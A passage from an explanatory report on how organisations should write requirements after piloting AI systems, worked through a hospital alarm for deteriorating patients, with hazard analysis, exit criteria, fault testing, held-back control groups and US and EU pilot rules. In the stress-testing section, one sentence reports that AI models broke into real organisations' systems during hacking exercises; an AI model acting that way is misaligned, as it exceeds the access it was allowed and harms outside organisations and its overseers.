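STPA took 23% longer than FMEA and yielded 36% more requirements. But the shares in the first column add up to 100%, so they only compare the methods with one another and don't measure how many hazards all three missed. The experiment also didn't test whether the extra requirements would prevent accidents, and most of the students were new to safety analysis.

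FMEA would probably have found the laboratory feed too, since the feed is a component that can fail. STPA should help more when no component fails, such as when a nurse silences an alert and then gets called away.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in existing services. Finding these defects at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Google made this estimate itself, with hindsight, but even one major incident could easily cost more than the engineers' time.

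The main objection is that people can list only the hazards they think of. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares the standard method with an extended version that also covers how developers build a machine learning model. The standard method found only some of the hazards that the extended version found. However, the extended version took longer, and the researchers who designed it also made the comparison.

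A hospital can roughly estimate how many hazards it has missed by having two teams list them separately. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team has found two-thirds of the second team's hazards. If it has also found two-thirds of all hazards, there are about 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different hazards, so about five are still missing. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss hazards that are hard to imagine.

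### Recording where each requirement came from

A specification can state the source of each requirement, such as field data, hazard analysis, law or someone's judgement. It should also distinguish problems that the pilot team looked for and didn't find from problems that the pilot couldn't have revealed, because both are missing from the logs.

| Requirement for the hospital alarm | Source | What the pilot showed |
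|---|---|---|
| Alerts go to nurses' phones | Field data | Observed: slow responses at night |
| Alerts stay on the screen until someone records a visit | Hazard analysis | Observed to be absent: staff checked all 240 alerts and none disappeared early |
| Staff learn within five minutes that data are missing | Hazard analysis | Not observed: nobody logged feed failures |
| Only authorised staff can see patients' data | Law | Not observed: nobody tried to break in |

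Applying the rule of three to the check of 240 alerts gives an upper bound of about 1.2% on the share that disappear early. The hospital can't calculate a similar bound for the feed because it doesn't know whether the feed ever failed.

*Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Siemens engineers did something similar when replacing a device that detects cooling faults in electric motors. The old device relied on vibrations from mechanical faults, such as a broken fan blade. The new one will use machine learning and several sensors. In three workshops, two of the engineers and two academics listed what the engineers knew about motors and drew a diagram of what causes what.

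Heyn and colleagues reasoned that some mechanical faults make a motor vibrate without affecting its cooling. They therefore required that the new device never diagnose a cooling fault from vibrations alone, and that its training data include vibrating motors with working cooling systems. They also asked for an extra sensor to measure the surrounding temperature, because a change in the weather can look like a fault. Developers who had only the old device's records would probably have relied heavily on vibrations, because that device measured them. But this was a proposal with one worked example, and they didn't test whether the new model became more reliable.

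There is better evidence that traceable requirements help people who change software later. Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed (2015) gave 71 people maintenance tasks on unfamiliar programs. Those who could see which code implemented which requirement worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. The study's links connected requirements to code, though, and links from requirements to the reasons for them may be less useful.

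Labels can also backfire, because a manager who is short of money may start by cutting the requirements marked "judgement" or "not observed". The hospital could reduce this risk with a rule that a successful pilot doesn't justify removing a safety requirement unless someone can show that the problem had a fair chance to appear and that staff would have noticed it.

### Deciding in advance what counts as success

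Exit criteria are the conditions under which an organisation will expand, change or end a pilot. They are useful only if the organisation sets them, and describes how staff will measure each one, before the pilot starts. Clinical researchers often use a traffic-light scheme. Under such a scheme, the hospital might expand the pilot if the alarm catches at least 80% of deteriorating patients, revise the alarm if it catches between 65% and 80%, and end the pilot if it catches less than 65%.

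The method of measurement matters as much as the threshold. In the earlier example, staff overlooked most of the alarm's misses, so its measured sensitivity was 86% and the light would have been green. If the hospital had committed to checking a random sample of patients without alerts, it would have measured roughly the true figure of 60%, and the light would have been red.

Such commitments seem to have changed results in medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers seldom had to register their main outcome beforehand, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things also changed over those years, including the treatments doctors already had, but researchers' loss of freedom to choose an outcome afterwards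 probably explains part of the drop.

A hospital that looked only at its chosen measures might never have learned about the empty desk at night. It can still add such discoveries to the specification, note that they came from the pilot, and check them in the next pilot. An organisation can also disregard its own criteria. Bayesian Health missed its sensitivity target and still got clearance, but because it had set the target beforehand, anyone reading the summary can see that it missed.

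### Breaking things on purpose

If the laboratory feed breaks down once every three years, waiting for breakdowns is a slow way to learn whether the alarm works. On a test copy of the system, engineers could disconnect the feed 300 times in a day. If the alarm warned staff correctly every time, the upper bound on the share of breakdowns it mishandles would be 1%. Even at that rate, the hospital could expect one mishandled breakdown in 300 years.

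This holds only if real breakdowns resemble the simulated ones. A faulty feed might instead deliver another patient's results, which the software could accept without flagging an error. The engineers should simulate different faults and test conditions outside the pilot, such as a ward with half its usual staff or patients on drugs that mask signs of illness.

A study of 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data supports testing in this way (Ding Yuan and colleagues, 2014). In 92% of the 48 catastrophic failures, the software had detected a smaller error and then handled it badly. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. This code seldom runs when everything is working, so a pilot with few errors may hardly test it. The study looked back at known failures, and the right test is easier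 to identify after a failure than before it.

Stress tests take engineers' time, and they can also affect systems outside the test. AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. For the hospital, a test copy with no connection to real patients should be enough to prevent this.

### Holding some patients back

A successful alarm makes the patients it flags look less ill in the records, which can mislead the developers of version 2. To measure this effect, the hospital can have the software score every patient but withhold some alerts at random.

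Suppose the alarm flags 500 patients during the pilot but withholds the alert for 50 of them. Of those 50, 20 (40%) get worse, compared with 90 (20%) of the 450 whose nurses receive an alert. The alerts and the care that follows have therefore cut the risk by about 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6 to 34. A developer who used the whole log would estimate such patients' risk at 22%, but the 50 patients without alerts show that it is about 40% when no alert is sent.

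About 10 of those 50 patients got worse when an alert would have prevented it, which is an obvious objection to withholding alerts. But before the pilot, nobody knows whether the alarm helps, and it might do harm by distracting nurses from other patients. Patients whose alerts are withheld still get ordinary care, and the hospital can end the comparison early if the benefit becomes clear. It could also introduce the alarm one ward at a time, in random order, so that every ward eventually gets it. Once good trials have shown that an alarm saves lives, withholding it is much harder to defend.

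Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, introduced an alarm for deteriorating patients at 19 hospitals in stages. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues (2020) compared about 15,500 hospital stays in which the alarm went off with about 28,500 in which the patient's score would have set it off, but the hospital had not yet switched it on. After they adjusted for other differences, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the alarm (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

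The order of the hospitals wasn't random, so some of the difference may have other causes. Specially trained nurses also reviewed each alert remotely before calling the ward. A specification that described only the software would leave out the nurses.

### Outsiders and near misses

People who have spent a year on a pilot usually want it to succeed. Independent testers have less at stake, and they look for problems that users have no reason to report, as the Army's security review of its command network did. Independent testing costs money and takes time, and its findings help only if they arrive before the major decisions. The Predator's testers, for example, reported after the Air Force had bought nearly all of its drones.

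Staff can report near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, like the fuses that kept blowing on the Therac-20. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and the regulator generally doesn't punish people for unintentional mistakes they report promptly. Flying has become much safer since then, but so much else has changed that it is hard to say how much the reports contributed.

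Such reports are likely to be incomplete. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had reported only 14% of the events that harmed patients in its sample. If staff reported alarm failures at the same rate, the upper bound on the failure rate after a pilot with 2,000 patients and no reports would be about 1.1%, instead of 0.15% with complete reporting.

A low number of reports is also a poor target. If the specification for version 2 required fewer near misses than version 1 had, the easiest way to comply would be to stop reporting them. The hospital would do better to require that staff can report a problem in under a minute and that someone answers every report.

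### Standards for hazards nobody has thought of

ISO 21448, a standard for automated vehicles published in 2022, combines several of these remedies. It deals with harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but the software doesn't recognise an overturned lorry. Developers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They change the design to address known hazards, and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and varied test drives. The search continues after the vehicle goes on sale.

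UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires developers to provide a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It contains long lists of things to consider, and developers must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. They must also choose indicators that will show during use whether the argument's assumptions still hold. The hospital could likewise track how long the alarm goes without fresh data before staff find out.

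Any search for unknown hazards has to stop at some point. A formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, can help to decide when. If *n* cases have produced *k* kinds of surprise that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next case brings a new kind is about

$$\frac{k}{n}$$

Suppose six kinds of unexpected event each happened once among the hospital's 2,000 patients. The chance that the next patient brings a new kind is then about 0.3%. A hospital that expected 50,000 patients a year would therefore expect many more kinds of unexpected event. The formula covers only events that someone would notice, so it leaves out patients whom the alarm silently missed.

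Nobody seems to have measured whether companies that follow either standard have fewer accidents. A company could also write a persuasive safety case for a dangerous product, which is one reason UL 4600 calls for independent assessment.

### What the law asks of a pilot

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum M-25-21 described earlier, exempts qualifying federal pilots from the minimum practices for high-impact AI. There is a reasonable case for this, because full paperwork for a trial with 50 people might cost more than the trial, and an agency that can't run small pilots may buy a large system without piloting it first.

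The exemption ends with the pilot. Before full deployment, the agency must complete an impact assessment, and someone who took no part in the development must review it. But the people who write the assessment may have spent months looking at the pilot's results before they look for hazards.

The memorandum was still in force in August 2026. Agencies had until 3 April that year to apply the practices to high-impact AI already in use or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 deployed uses. The department retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment, where the practices don't apply. The rule was meant to stop the use of systems that weren't ready. Some other agencies were behind, and NASA hadn't finished the independent review of its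 only high-impact use.

Whether an AI use counts as high-impact may matter more than the pilot exemption, because uses that aren't high-impact are permanently exempt from the practices. In August, the government's personnel office (OPM) advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants usually isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the evidence and the reasoning before adopting the result. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM argued that failing to adopt AI may be harming the "efficiency and quality" of hiring. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer guidance but objected that such a tool can strongly affect who gets a job and still be exempt from the safeguards.

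The European Union is stricter about testing before a product goes on sale. A company can join a regulatory sandbox, which a draft European Commission act describes as a controlled framework for developing and testing innovative AI under supervision for a limited time. *Article 60* of the EU AI Act also lets a company test a high-risk system on the public outside a sandbox.

| | US federal pilot exemption | EU testing under Article 60 |
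|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agency's own chief AI officer | A national authority, whose silence for 30 days usually counts as approval |
| Plan | No specific requirement | Objectives, methods, population and monitoring, in writing |
| Time limit | "Limited", with no number | Six months, which the company can extend by another six |
| Consent | People can opt in or out when possible | Informed consent, with an exception for some law enforcement |
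| Serious incidents | No specific requirement | The company must report them and fix the problem or suspend the test |

The EU's written plan comes close to requiring exit criteria. The law also describes real-world testing partly as a way to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements, so those requirements are set before any test data are collected. But in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards were late. These obligations will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to AI built into products from August 2028.

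The same regulation expanded testing through provisions that took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. Article 60 now lets companies test AI in more kinds of product, and the EU AI Act's *Article 60a* lets member states that adopt their own frameworks permit tests in further sectors. Member states have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Many companies will therefore be able to run tests before the detailed standards for judging the results are ready.

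The EU's conditions for tests do more to protect participants than to keep needed requirements in the next specification. A feed that fails once every three years has about a 15% chance of failing during a six-month test. People who consent may differ from those who refuse, which matters if the next version is for everyone. The company must also make sure that people can disregard or reverse the AI's output. This lets a nurse disregard a false alert, but it doesn't help when the alarm fails to sound, because there is no output to reverse.

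### Are the extra requirements worth the delay?

Countless possible events don't happen during a pilot, such as a meteorite hitting the server room. The hospital could never finish writing a requirement for each one, and some of the requirements would do harm, like the rule that set off an alert whenever a sensor slipped for ten seconds.

Grouping hazards by their effect keeps the list shorter. A single requirement that staff always find out when the alarm isn't working covers a failed feed, a dead server and much less likely causes. The hospital can rank the remaining hazards by how much harm they could do and how cheaply it could prevent them. If it decides to accept a hazard, it should record who made the decision and why.

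Of these remedies, held-back groups have the strongest support, because they directly measure what a tool does to patients and to its own data. The figures for fault testing and exit criteria come from other fields or from looking back at known failures. Experiments show that STPA produces more requirements than older methods, but not that it makes systems safer. There is still no evidence that any of these remedies improves the specification written after an AI pilot. Training AI models on general principles may also help with situations that nobody listed, though the results so far are mixed.

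Delay can cost lives too. Suppose a working alarm would prevent *L* deaths a month, and a further check would take *T* months. The check has a probability *q* of finding a serious fault, which would otherwise cause *H* deaths before anyone noticed it. Counting only deaths, the check is worth the wait if

$$qH > LT$$

If the alarm would prevent two deaths a month, delaying it a month for a check with a 10% chance of finding a fault is worthwhile only if the fault would cause more than 20 deaths. A one-day test of the feed with the same chance of finding a fault is worthwhile even if the fault would cause only one death. A hazard analysis might cause no delay if the team does it while the hospital is still negotiating the contract.

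This favours quick checks before the launch and slower ones during a gradual expansion, at least when the possible harm is limited. A long delay may be justified if a fault could kill thousands of people. The calculation also depends on *L*, the number of deaths the alarm prevents, which supporters of a new system may overestimate. The hospital won't know *L* with much confidence until it has compared patients who had the alarm with similar patients who didn't.
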